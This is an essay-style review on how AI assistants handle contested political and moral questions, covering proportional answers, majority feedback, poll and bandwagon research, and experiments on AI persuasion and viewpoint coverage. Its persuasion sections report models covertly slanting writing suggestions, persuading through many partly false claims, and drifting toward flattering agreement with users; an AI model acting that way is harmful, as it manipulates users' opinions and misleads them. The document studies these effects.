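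Developers who ask the public about rules still have to decide whom to ask. Anthropic asked Americans, Meta chose four countries where it has many users, and OpenAI required participants to read English. But a developer has to make this choice only once, in public, whereas proportional answers require a reference population for every question.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that participants in projects of this kind give input but have no power over the final model. OpenAI's account supports this objection. The company adopted some of the changes that its participants' rankings suggested, postponed or rejected others, and did not check with the participants afterwards that it had understood them.

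## Would proportional answers strengthen majorities?

Whichever population a developer chooses, proportional answers give its most common view the most exposure. If some users adopt that view as a result, the next poll will show more support for it, and the assistant will then give it even more exposure.

### Where the worry comes from

People worried that majorities reinforce themselves long before AI assistants existed. In *Democracy in America*, based on his travels in the 1830s, Alexis de Tocqueville argued that a majority has a power no king has, because it can change what people are willing to think as well as punish what they do. Tocqueville describes an author who publishes an unpopular opinion, believing that many people share it. His opponents attack him loudly, the people who agree with him say nothing, and eventually he falls silent too.

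Tocqueville traced this power to equality. People who regard one another as equals see no reason to defer to any one person, but for the same reason they trust the crowd. They reason that if everyone judges about equally well, the majority is probably right. Condorcet's theorem formalizes a similar idea. Tocqueville accepted that everyone has to take many opinions on trust, since nobody has time to check them all, but he feared that citizens of a democracy would take too many of them "ready-made" from the majority. An assistant that reports poll shares on request would make that very easy.

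The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that losing a minority view is harmful because the view may be true or partly true. Even when the majority is right, he thought, people come to hold its view out of habit and can't defend it once nobody challenges it. He also thought that whichever of two competing opinions is in the minority at the time deserves more encouragement, because people are more likely to neglect it. This counts against both sampling and reporting, since each gives the minority view the least prominence.

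Neither writer had survey evidence. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who ran a polling institute in West Germany, tried to supply some in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). In her theory, people fear isolation, so they keep estimating which opinions are gaining ground. People who think their opinion is gaining speak freely, while people who think theirs is losing keep quiet. The opinion voiced more freely then seems stronger than it is, which quiets more of its opponents.

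To test this, her institute asked people to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would join a conversation about a controversial subject. In August 1972 it compared two groups who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of the 229 people who welcomed this, 53% said they would discuss it with other passengers, compared with 28% of the 388 who considered it a danger. That makes about 121 willing speakers among the supporters and 109 among the opponents. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about five to three, but a passenger judging by the conversation would have thought supporters were slightly ahead.

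In this case the larger group kept quiet, apparently because its members thought they were losing. And minorities don't always fall silent. On two subjects, Noelle-Neumann found minorities of 17% to 25% who were at least as willing to talk as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can leave a hard core of people who no longer mind being isolated.

Later research has usually found a small effect. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others share one's political opinion and expressing it. If half of a population feel that others share their opinion, and half of the population speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 45% of the rest. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours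 about issues that touched their own lives, which would make those figures 67% and 33%.

A correlation doesn't show that the opinion climate causes the silence, since confident people may both talk more and assume that others agree with them. *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence* gives somewhat better evidence, from a three-wave survey about unemployment. Changes in how people saw the opinion climate went with changes in their willingness to speak, as the theory predicts.

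Nobody risks isolation by disagreeing with a chatbot in private. But users who learn from an assistant that few people share their view still know this in conversations with family, where believing they are in the minority most discourages people from speaking up.

### A model of the feedback

A simple model shows how the different policies could change opinion over time. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. To keep to two sides in the voting example, count the 30% who would make everyone vote and the 10% who would compel only first-time voters as a single camp of 40% in favour of compulsion. Let p be the share of people who favour voluntary voting. In each period a fraction L of the population, chosen at random, adopt whatever view the assistant gives them, and everyone else keeps their own. If g(p) is the share of replies that favour voluntary voting, the share in the next period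 is

(1 − L)p + L × g(p).

If p = 0.6 and L = 0.1, ten people in every hundred adopt the assistant's view. Six of those ten already favoured voluntary voting. Under proportional sampling, 40% of the six hear the case for compulsion, so 2.4 people switch to favouring compulsion. The other four favoured compulsion, and 60% of them hear the case for voluntary voting, so 2.4 people switch the other way. Support for voluntary voting therefore stays at 60%.

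If the assistant always voices the majority view, nobody leaves the majority, and a tenth of the remaining minority joins it each period. After ten periods, the majority has grown from 60% to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 86%.

| What the assistant voices | g(p) | Share for voluntary voting after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| A view drawn in proportion to current opinion | p | 60% |
| A view drawn at a temperature of 0.5 | p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) | 72% |
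| Always the majority view | 1 | 86% |
| Each side equally often | 0.5 | 53% |
| A view drawn from an old survey with 40% in favour | 0.4 | 47% |

An assistant that always voices the majority view also magnifies small leads. A country that starts with 51% in favour of voluntary voting ends with 83%, and one that starts with 49% ends with 17%. Tocqueville thought that American minorities accepted majority rule because they hoped to become majorities, and such an assistant would give them much less reason to hope for that.

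In the second row, the temperature turns 60/40 odds into about 69/31, which is enough to make the majority grow. Language models' own random draws are often far more lopsided than this, so a developer who relied on them could end up close to the third row while believing the assistant was in the first.

Matching an old survey has the opposite problem. In the last row, 20% of the population had switched to supporting voluntary voting since the survey, and the assistant persuades most of them to switch back. Real opinion can move just as far. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) note in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* that support for gay marriage in the United States rose from 37% to 58% in less than ten years. An assistant still matching the first figure would have opposed gay marriage in 63% of its replies when most Americans supported it.

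Sampling leaves opinion unchanged only if both sides are equally persuasive. Suppose people who hear the case for voluntary voting are persuaded at rate a, and people who hear the case for compulsion are persuaded at rate b. The share p who favour voluntary voting then changes by p(1 − p)(a − b) in each period. The more persuasive side gains whether or not it has the majority, but it gains slowly while it is small. With rates of 12% and 8%, the more persuasive view gains one percentage point in a period if half the population holds it, but only 0.04 points if 1% holds it, because hardly anyone hears it. Mill would have objected to this, even though the majority does not grow, because a good new idea would stay obscure for a long time.

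Reporting needs a different calculation because the assistant doesn't argue for either side. The result depends on how many people switch to voluntary voting when they learn that 60% of adults favour it. If a tenth of the population learn the figure in each period, and a quarter of the opponents among them switch, the majority reaches 69% after ten periods. If nobody switches, it stays at 60%.

### Whether people follow polls

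Political scientists call the tendency to adopt a view because many others hold it the *bandwagon effect*. Rothschild and Malhotra looked for it in an online survey of 234 Americans in the winter of 2011–12. Participants first gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for each of three policies: reducing the number of US troops in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, they read what percentage of Americans supported each policy. These figures were said to come from the best available polls, but the researchers had drawn them at random between 20% and 80%. Participants then rated the policies again.

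People who read that 80% of Americans supported a policy ended up about 8 points more favourable to it than people who read that 20% did. The difference was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for troop reductions and 3.5 for public financing, and only the first was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that free trade stood out because it divided the parties less and because people had less idea what others thought about it. With so few participants, though, the differences between the three policies could also be due to chance.

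The evidence about who moved is firmer. The researchers estimate that someone who started at exactly 50 would move nearly 19 points between the lowest and highest poll figures, while someone who started at 0 or 100 wouldn't move at all. So a percentage is most likely to sway someone who asks an assistant about compulsory voting because they have no view yet.

An effect of this size is still too weak to make a majority keep growing. That would require each extra point in the poll to add at least one point of support, and here each adds about 0.135 points (eight points of support for a 60-point difference in the poll). Suppose everyone in the country guesses that 50% of adults favour voluntary voting, and an assistant tells them all that 60% do. Support rises by about 1.4 points. The next report includes this increase and adds another 0.2 points. Later changes are negligible, so the majority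 settles at about 61.6%. With the larger effect for free trade, it settles at 62.9%.

This calculation assumes that a second report affects people only if the figure has changed. Hearing "60% say no" every week might wear people down in a way that one survey can't detect. Participants in the experiment saw each figure only once and answered straight afterwards, so the experiment also can't show whether the effect lasts. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) adds evidence that media reports of public preferences can reinforce themselves, though only under some conditions.

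Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017), in *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, tested the feedback loop. They asked members of a Norwegian survey panel whether measles vaccination should be mandatory and whether Norway should take more Syrian refugees than planned. In each round, they randomly divided 425 people between a group that saw a pie chart of earlier answers and a group that didn't. The first chart showed the answers of only 10 to 15 people, so it was likely to be misleading. Each later chart showed the answers of the previous group that had seen a chart, so any influence could build up from round to round.

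On refugees, the first chart showed 40% in favour. Support was 52% in the group that saw it and 61% in the next group. People who saw no chart gave similar answers, and the difference between them and the people who saw charts was never statistically significant, so the rise isn't clear evidence of a bandwagon effect. On vaccination, the first chart showed 93% in favour. People who saw charts agreed slightly more strongly than people who didn't, but again the difference wasn't significant. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise.

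The Norwegian result is compatible with the American one. If people misjudged public opinion by 20 points, the American estimate implies that a chart would shift their own views by fewer than 3 points, and a comparison among 425 people would probably not detect that. Arnesen and colleagues also found signs of influence that the averages didn't show. People who saw the vaccination charts raised their estimates of how many others agreed, and their own support seemed to rise with those estimates. On both issues, people who saw a chart were about a quarter less likely to choose "neither agree nor disagree". Reporting shares may therefore push undecided users to pick a side even when it doesn't increase support for the majority view.

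### The music market

The strongest evidence that popularity leads to more popularity concerns taste. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people, most recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

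In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among visitors who saw no download counts. The popular songs also differed from world to world, although each had the same songs and similar visitors. The songs that people liked best without counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the page listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid.

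The public's split on a question may not be a neutral starting point. If people formed their views on compulsory voting partly by watching one another, a 60/40 split may depend partly on who spoke first, and the same people with the same arguments could have split 45/55. An assistant that sampled its answers in proportion to public opinion would preserve the effects of that luck.

The counts affected attention as well as judgment, since visitors could use them to decide which of 48 songs to try. A user who asks about voting has only a few views to consider, so the effect on attention should be weaker. The second experiment still suggests caution in ordering a long list of views, because putting the most popular one first could strengthen its lead.

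Wrong figures can create support too. In a similar later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants used a music market in which the researchers had inverted the true popularity ranking. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole didn't come to match the inverted ranking. When a language model states from memory how many people hold each view, it sometimes gets the majority wrong, and an assistant that repeated such a mistake to millions of users could make it partly true.

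### When people misjudge the majority

True figures can also correct people's mistakes about what others think. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most people privately hold a view but think that few others do. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found an example among young married men in Saudi Arabia. The great majority privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the true figure. These men were about nine percentage points more likely to sign their wives up for a job-search service. Some months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

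Mistakes of this kind can be widespread. In 2024 Peter Andre and his colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. On average, 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. In a separate experiment in the United States, the same researchers found that telling people how many others were trying to fight climate change led them to donate more to a climate charity.

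Tocqueville's silenced author would also have benefited from a poll, if as many people agreed with him as he had imagined. The West Germans who feared socialism would have too, since they outnumbered its supporters on the train. Neither an assistant that always voiced one view nor one that sampled from the population's views could have helped any of them, because a single reply doesn't show how many people agree with it.

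But the Saudi result, like the bandwagon effect, depends on people's concern for what others think. Learning the true figure freed men who already supported women working to act on their view. Men who opposed it learned that they were a smaller minority than they had thought, which might have pressured them to conform. People who value women's freedom to work will welcome that pressure, but on a question where the majority was wrong, the same kind of report would put equal pressure on the people who were right.

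Accurate figures can help minorities too. If people believe that 80% of the country favours voluntary voting, a report of 60% makes the majority seem smaller. Based on the average effect that Rothschild and Malhotra measured, support for voluntary voting would then fall by about 2.7 points. Someone who thinks voting should be compulsory only for first-time voters may assume that nobody agrees until they learn that one adult in ten does. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people were far less likely to go along with a wrong majority when even one other person dissented.

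### Which policy the worry hits

Tocqueville's worry applies most directly to an assistant that always voices the majority view, which isn't a proportional policy. Defenders of proportional sampling can fairly point out that it avoids the feedback, as long as the survey is recent and ordinary software makes the draw. But sampling gives each user only one side of the argument, and Mill thought errors harden into prejudices when people hear only one side.

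Of the proportional policies, only reporting could strengthen a majority. The danger is greatest when users have no firm opinion and underestimate the majority's size, and when the public hasn't yet made up its mind. A new question about AI or genetic engineering could meet all three conditions, so reporting an early poll might shape the opinion the poll was meant to measure. On an old and partisan question such as abortion, most people have already chosen a side, so reporting poll figures would probably change opinion very little. The effects measured so far are small, and accurate figures sometimes correct a false impression that would otherwise keep people quiet. These effects are a reason for an assistant to be careful about when and how it gives the figures, but too weak a reason to withhold them from a user who wants to know what other people think.

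## How do an assistant's answers change what users think?

In the feedback model, a tenth of the population adopt whatever view the assistant gives them. Experiments can measure how much people's views actually change. Researchers typically ask people how much they agree with a political statement, have them talk to a language model that argues for one side, and then ask again. An average shift of ten points on a 100-point scale could come from everyone moving a little, so it doesn't mean that ten people in every hundred changed sides.

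An assistant's reply can influence a user in three ways. It can give her reasons to assess, such as the claim that politicians neglect people who don't vote. She can adopt the assistant's verdict on trust. Or she can learn what other people think and move towards their views. Most experiments don't separate the three, so a large effect doesn't show that anyone found an argument convincing.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

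Early studies looked at AI help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest used a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Without telling participants, the researchers had set the assistant to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and that it is bad when helping the other.

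In a survey straight after writing, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinion in the direction of its suggestions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Only 30% of people noticed that the suggestions were one-sided when the assistant contradicted their own view, and only 10% did when it agreed with them.

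The posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If its arguments had gradually convinced people, the posts should have drifted that way instead, so the arguments may not be the main explanation. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that writing itself may change opinions, because people who have put a view into words may infer that they hold it. This could happen because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes, people who write with an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offers.

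*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, and attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias didn't prevent the shift, and that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did. The comparison with ready-made arguments is the best evidence that the effect comes partly from writing a view down, which is separate from all three routes. A developer who wants to avoid changing users' opinions therefore has to consider how the assistant completes essays as well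 as how it answers questions.

### Models with and without instructions to take sides

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants asked it about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

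Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. About 54% of the people with a biased model recognised the bias, and they seemed to be swayed as much as everyone else. The sample was too small to rule out that recognising bias gives some protection, but warnings also failed to protect people in the writing experiments. The experiment measured only immediate effects.

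Those models were instructed to take a side, unlike an ordinary assistant. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports that models can influence voters without such instructions. The models it tested before the 2024 US election leaned towards Joe Biden, and Trump supporters who received subtly pro-Biden replies tended to become less supportive of Trump. This is a correlation, though, and what a voter types also affects the replies.

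Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such effect in a preregistered experiment on policy issues when the models had no instructions to argue for a side. The estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Yet the models leaned clearly towards the Democrats when they answered survey questions as voters. When the same models were instructed to argue for one side, voters moved over 10 percentage points further towards that side than voters who talked to the uninstructed models. The two studies may be compatible, since one concerned candidates and the other policies, but a model's survey answers are evidently a poor guide to its influence.

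A developer might adopt proportional sampling to avoid pushing one view on everybody, but every sampled reply argues for a side, as the instructed models did. Each user could then get a stronger push than an ordinary assistant gives today, even if the pushes cancel out across the population.

### Persuasion in conversation

Later experiments tested models that were trying to persuade. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that chatbots arguing for a candidate shifted voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

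A conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 10 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A single 200-word message from the same model moved them about 7 points, so one reply of ordinary length could produce most of the effect. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that across 18,978 conversations, newer models persuaded people more than any group of humans did, including champion debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later.

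| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

One conversation therefore has little effect after most of a year. But people use assistants every week, and no experiment has measured the effect of the same assistant repeatedly arguing the same side to someone. Under proportional sampling, the assistant would often switch sides between conversations, so the effects might partly cancel out even for a single user.

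Both studies attribute the persuasion mainly to information. In the 2025 study, models told to give facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, while models told only to be persuasive moved them 8.3. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over the best debaters disappeared.

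The results on accuracy are evidence against the idea that people respond to good reasons. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A user can in principle check each reason, but nobody checks 37 of them in a quarter of an hour, so she takes most of them on trust.

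### Trust and knowledge of other people

To isolate the effect of trust, an experiment has to either give people a verdict without reasons or give everyone the same reasons and vary how much they trust the source.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which an AI system gave answers without reasons. Participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw the system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Judging faces is different from judging a law, and participants knew that the system had been trained for the task. But in the experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice, an answer without arguments also influenced people, about as much as one with arguments.

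DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether lowering people's trust in a model makes it less persuasive. In their experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Some had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, which reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. So some of the effect depended on trust, but most of it remained despite the warning. The experiment dealt with factual errors, and trust could matter more or less on a question such as compulsory voting, which people can't settle by looking something up.

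None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning what other people think. The poll experiments do, but they don't involve an assistant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closest to doing both. American partisans talked to a chatbot that unexpectedly disagreed with them while representing their own party, or agreed with them while representing the other. The paper reports that these conversations reduced polarization. But participants also discussed the issue itself, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of learning that a party's supporters hold varied views. A chatbot that speaks as a Republican who favours gun control also doesn't show users how many real Republicans favour it.

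### Balanced replies

If one-sided replies move people towards one side, balanced replies might have no effect on their views, moderate their views, or only help them understand their opponents. The evidence on all three possibilities is limited.

Mixed evidence probably doesn't usually make opposing sides' views more extreme. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and said afterwards that it felt more strongly than before. But later experiments that measured attitudes both before and after have mostly found no such strengthening.

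A neutral model can still influence users' views. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on two topics that liberals tend to favour, multifamily housing and an old wildlife law. Most participants had begun by asking what the topic was. A plain description may make a policy sound sensible to someone who is hearing of it for the first time and has yet to form a view.

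The uninstructed models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study left average opinion unchanged, as one might hope a fair account would. But the average can stay the same when people change their minds in opposite directions, and it doesn't show whether anyone understood the other side better.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compared deliberately balanced replies with one-sided ones, but they measured whether people approved of the replies, not whether their opinions changed. Approval is a poor measure of persuasion because people can think well of a message without being persuaded by it, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out.

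### Replies that match the user

An assistant can personalise a reply by adapting its arguments to the user while keeping its conclusion, or by adapting the conclusion itself, and the two approaches carry different risks.

Adapting arguments to each person makes them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, models received each person's initial opinion and their explanation for it, and in some versions their age, gender and party. This raised the effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point.

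An assistant that matched each user's party or community would be adapting its conclusions, and the evidence on the effects of doing this is weaker. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, results with a model that shared the participant's politics differed significantly from those with the neutral model in all eight comparisons (two parties, four areas of spending). Results with a model of the opposite politics did so in four of the eight. On the obscure topics, an agreeing model made a significant difference in two of four comparisons, perhaps because some participants already agreed too strongly to move further. The groups were small, but the results suggest that an assistant that agrees with its users pushes them further in the direction they already lean.

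Users might well welcome replies that match their own views. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. In the writing experiments, people were also less likely to notice a slant they agreed with. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could therefore drift towards matching replies without deciding to.

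### What it takes to form one's own opinion

Suppose Ana and Beth both think voting should stay voluntary. They ask an assistant about it, read the same case for making it compulsory, and change their minds. Ana had never considered that politicians can safely ignore people who don't vote. She looks up who stays at home in her country and finds mostly the young and the poor. Then she thinks of her brother, who refuses to vote on religious grounds, decides that the law could exempt people like him, and concludes that a small fine for not voting is justified. Beth accepts the assistant's conclusion because she thinks it knows more about politics than she does.

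An experiment would measure the same shift in both women's views, although only Ana formed her own opinion. The assistant influenced her too, and nobody forms a view on voting without help, but her opinion is her own because she understands the reasons for it and has weighed them against things she cares about. She would reconsider if she learned that politicians in countries with compulsory voting neglect the poor just as much, whereas Beth would reconsider only if the assistant changed its answer.

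The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a moral claim on another person's word may know it is true without understanding why. Understanding means being able to explain the reasons in one's own words and apply them to new cases. If Ana and Beth were asked whether people should also have to vote in local elections, Ana could work out an answer, but Beth would have to ask again.

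Deferring is often sensible. Beth has no good way to estimate how much compulsory voting raises turnout, so relying on someone who has read the research is better than guessing. But whether higher turnout justifies a fine depends partly on how she values liberty and equality, which the assistant doesn't know unless she tells it. Even if the assistant's moral judgement were better than hers, by deferring to it she would hold a view that she couldn't defend to her neighbours or correct for herself.

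Ana's view is also less well supported than it seems. She read the case for one side, and the only objection she considered was her own. If the reply had argued for voluntary voting, she might have found it equally convincing and never thought about who wouldn't vote. To rule this out, she needs to have considered the best arguments for and against her view. The five policies differ in how much they help her do this, and in what they give Beth to rely on.

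| Policy | Reasons to weigh | A verdict to defer to | What others think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | For one view, chosen by chance | Yes, the view drawn | No |
| Proportional reporting | None | Only the majority's | Yes, with figures |
| Laying out the range | For each reasonable view | No | Only that people hold each view |
| Considered answer | For the view the assistant favours, perhaps with objections | Yes, the assistant's | No |
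| Abstaining | None, or background facts | No | No |

Beth fares worst under sampling, because she trusts a verdict that was drawn at random. Ana gets nothing to reason with from reporting, though she may learn how much resistance a new law would meet. If the assistant abstains, both women keep the views they started with unless they look elsewhere. Even background facts can influence them. Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out that a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools may take the current figure as a recommendation.

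None of these experiments compares all five policies. Fisher et al. and Aldahoul et al. compared one-sided replies with neutral or ordinary ones. A one-sided reply could represent either proportional sampling or a considered answer, since a single reply looks the same under both. The neutral model falls somewhere between abstaining and laying out the range of views, since it declined to take a stance on 76% of the statements in a political questionnaire.

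None of these experiments tested an assistant that reports what share of a population holds each view. The likely effect of such reports has to be inferred from studies in which people read poll figures on a page, without a conversation or an assistant they had come to trust. A direct test would randomly assign users to the five kinds of reply, then ask for their opinion and the best argument on each side, and ask for their opinion again some months later. The question about arguments matters most because it is the only one that could distinguish Ana from Beth.

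## Is it better to lay out the range of views?

Ana needed the best arguments on each side to be confident in her view on compulsory voting, and laying out the range of views is the only one of the five policies that aims to supply them. That makes it more useful than either kind of proportional answer for most questions about values. But the developer has to decide which views count as reasonable and how much space to give each, and getting either decision wrong can mislead users.

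### Drawing the Overton window

Sorensen and colleagues include a view in the range if it has either suggestive evidence or significant public support. A developer who wants a rule for every question could count supporters, test the evidence or ask experts, and each method leaves out different people.

The simplest way to choose which views to include is to count their supporters. A threshold of 5% keeps all three views on voting, while a threshold of 20% drops view C. Low thresholds let in popular mistakes. In the survey that Wagner and Abend cite, 10% of Americans think the Earth is flat, the same share that holds view C in the voting example. High thresholds leave out views that only later become widely accepted. When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, in 1958, 4% approved, so even a 5% threshold would have excluded that view. In 2021, 94% approved.

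Stray and colleagues suggest a more principled way to count. The developer chooses a number of sides, k, and an algorithm guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With three sides, a group needs a third of the population, so view B, with 30%, is guaranteed a place only if there are at least four. View C is guaranteed one only with ten. Choosing k is therefore another way of setting a threshold, with the advantage that it also fixes the length of the reply. They defend counting people rather than judging ideas, even when the ideas are dangerous, because a group shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for incitement to imminent violence.

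Requiring views to be supported by evidence would exclude the claim that the Earth is flat. This test suits disputed facts, such as the effect of a minimum wage, but works badly for values. A Catholic who opposes euthanasia because she believes life belongs to God has no evidence that a secular person would accept, but an account of the euthanasia debate without her view would be inaccurate. A weaker test could exclude only views that depend on a factual mistake. It would keep the Catholic's view but exclude opposition to a vaccine based on the belief that it contains a microchip.

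Experts would add views that hardly anyone else has considered. For example, some political philosophers have defended letting only a random sample of citizens vote, after those citizens have studied the issues, and a poll of the public would not turn up that view. But experts may not know or respect the reasons that people unlike them have for their views.

In practice, a model's training often sets the window without anyone choosing a rule. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for and found that most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. Most would argue for left-wing liberal positions more extreme than their own defaults. Meta's Llama models covered more positions with each version from 2 to 4, reaching up to half of the political map. Sorensen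 and colleagues suggest sampling a model many times to approximate the window, but the result would leave out the same positions the model does.

### How many views do models cover?

Lake and colleagues found that post-training already moves models towards giving both sides, but a reply can mention two sides and still leave out many people's views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many people's views were left out. Their test, OvertonBench, used 1,208 participants representative of the United States, eight models and 60 questions, 15 on political issues and 45 on values and everyday life.

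The researchers drew the viewpoints from participants instead of writing a list in advance. Participants wrote short answers to a question and voted agree, disagree or neutral on other people's answers. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, splitting off outliers and merging similar groups until the number of groups stopped changing. The groups were fairly coherent. People approved of 85% of the statements by other members of their group and 49% of the statements by outsiders. The political questions produced 9.6 groups on average, and the others produced 7.1.

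Each participant also read the models' replies and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective. A reply covers a viewpoint if the average rating in that group is at least 4. The main score ignores how many people hold each view:

coverage = groups covered / all groups.

A second score weights the groups by size:

weighted coverage = people in the groups covered / all people.

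Suppose a reply on compulsory voting gets average ratings of 4.3 from supporters of view A, 4.1 from supporters of B and 2.5 from supporters of C. Its coverage is 0.67 and its weighted coverage is 0.90.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Weighted coverage ranged from 0.43 to 0.53, so models did somewhat better with common views. Coverage and weighted coverage can differ widely on a single question. All eight models together covered only 69% of the viewpoints.

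| Question | Model | Viewpoints covered | Share of participants holding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay conversion therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 82% |
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 8 | 7% |
| Gun control | o4-mini | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Gun control | The other seven models | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Universal basic income | DeepSeek V3 | 1 of 6 | 2% |

The main score would rank Claude's reply on Russia well above its reply on conversion therapy, although the first satisfied few people and the second satisfied most. In the last row, the viewpoint that DeepSeek V3 covered on basic income probably belonged to one person, since about 60 people answered each question.

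The low scores show that models leave many people feeling unrepresented, but a perfect score would be a poor target. The question about defunding the police produced 17 viewpoints, and few users would read a reply that covered all of them fairly. Stray and colleagues make the same objection, and add that including one group's view can lower another group's approval of the reply. Participants may also have rated a reply poorly when it stated their view accurately but included a paragraph on their opponents' view.

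A reply can also look neutral because it says little. Raters in another survey tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted, with a correlation of 0.41 across seven models. Seven models are too few to rule out chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bland centrist reply offends nobody while leaving out most of what people think. Training a model only to appear neutral could therefore make its coverage worse.

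The researchers scored three later models on the political questions by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, against 0.36 for the older o4-mini, so newer models were not clearly better. The predictions ranked the original models much as people had, but were 0.10 too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large error on this scale.

Coverage also depends on what users reveal about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' replies with claims drawn from real online answers, and found that the replies covered fewer views when the model was given the user's beliefs, even though those users most need the other views. Coverage for particular countries or communities is largely unknown, since Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey of the field found no eligible study of it.

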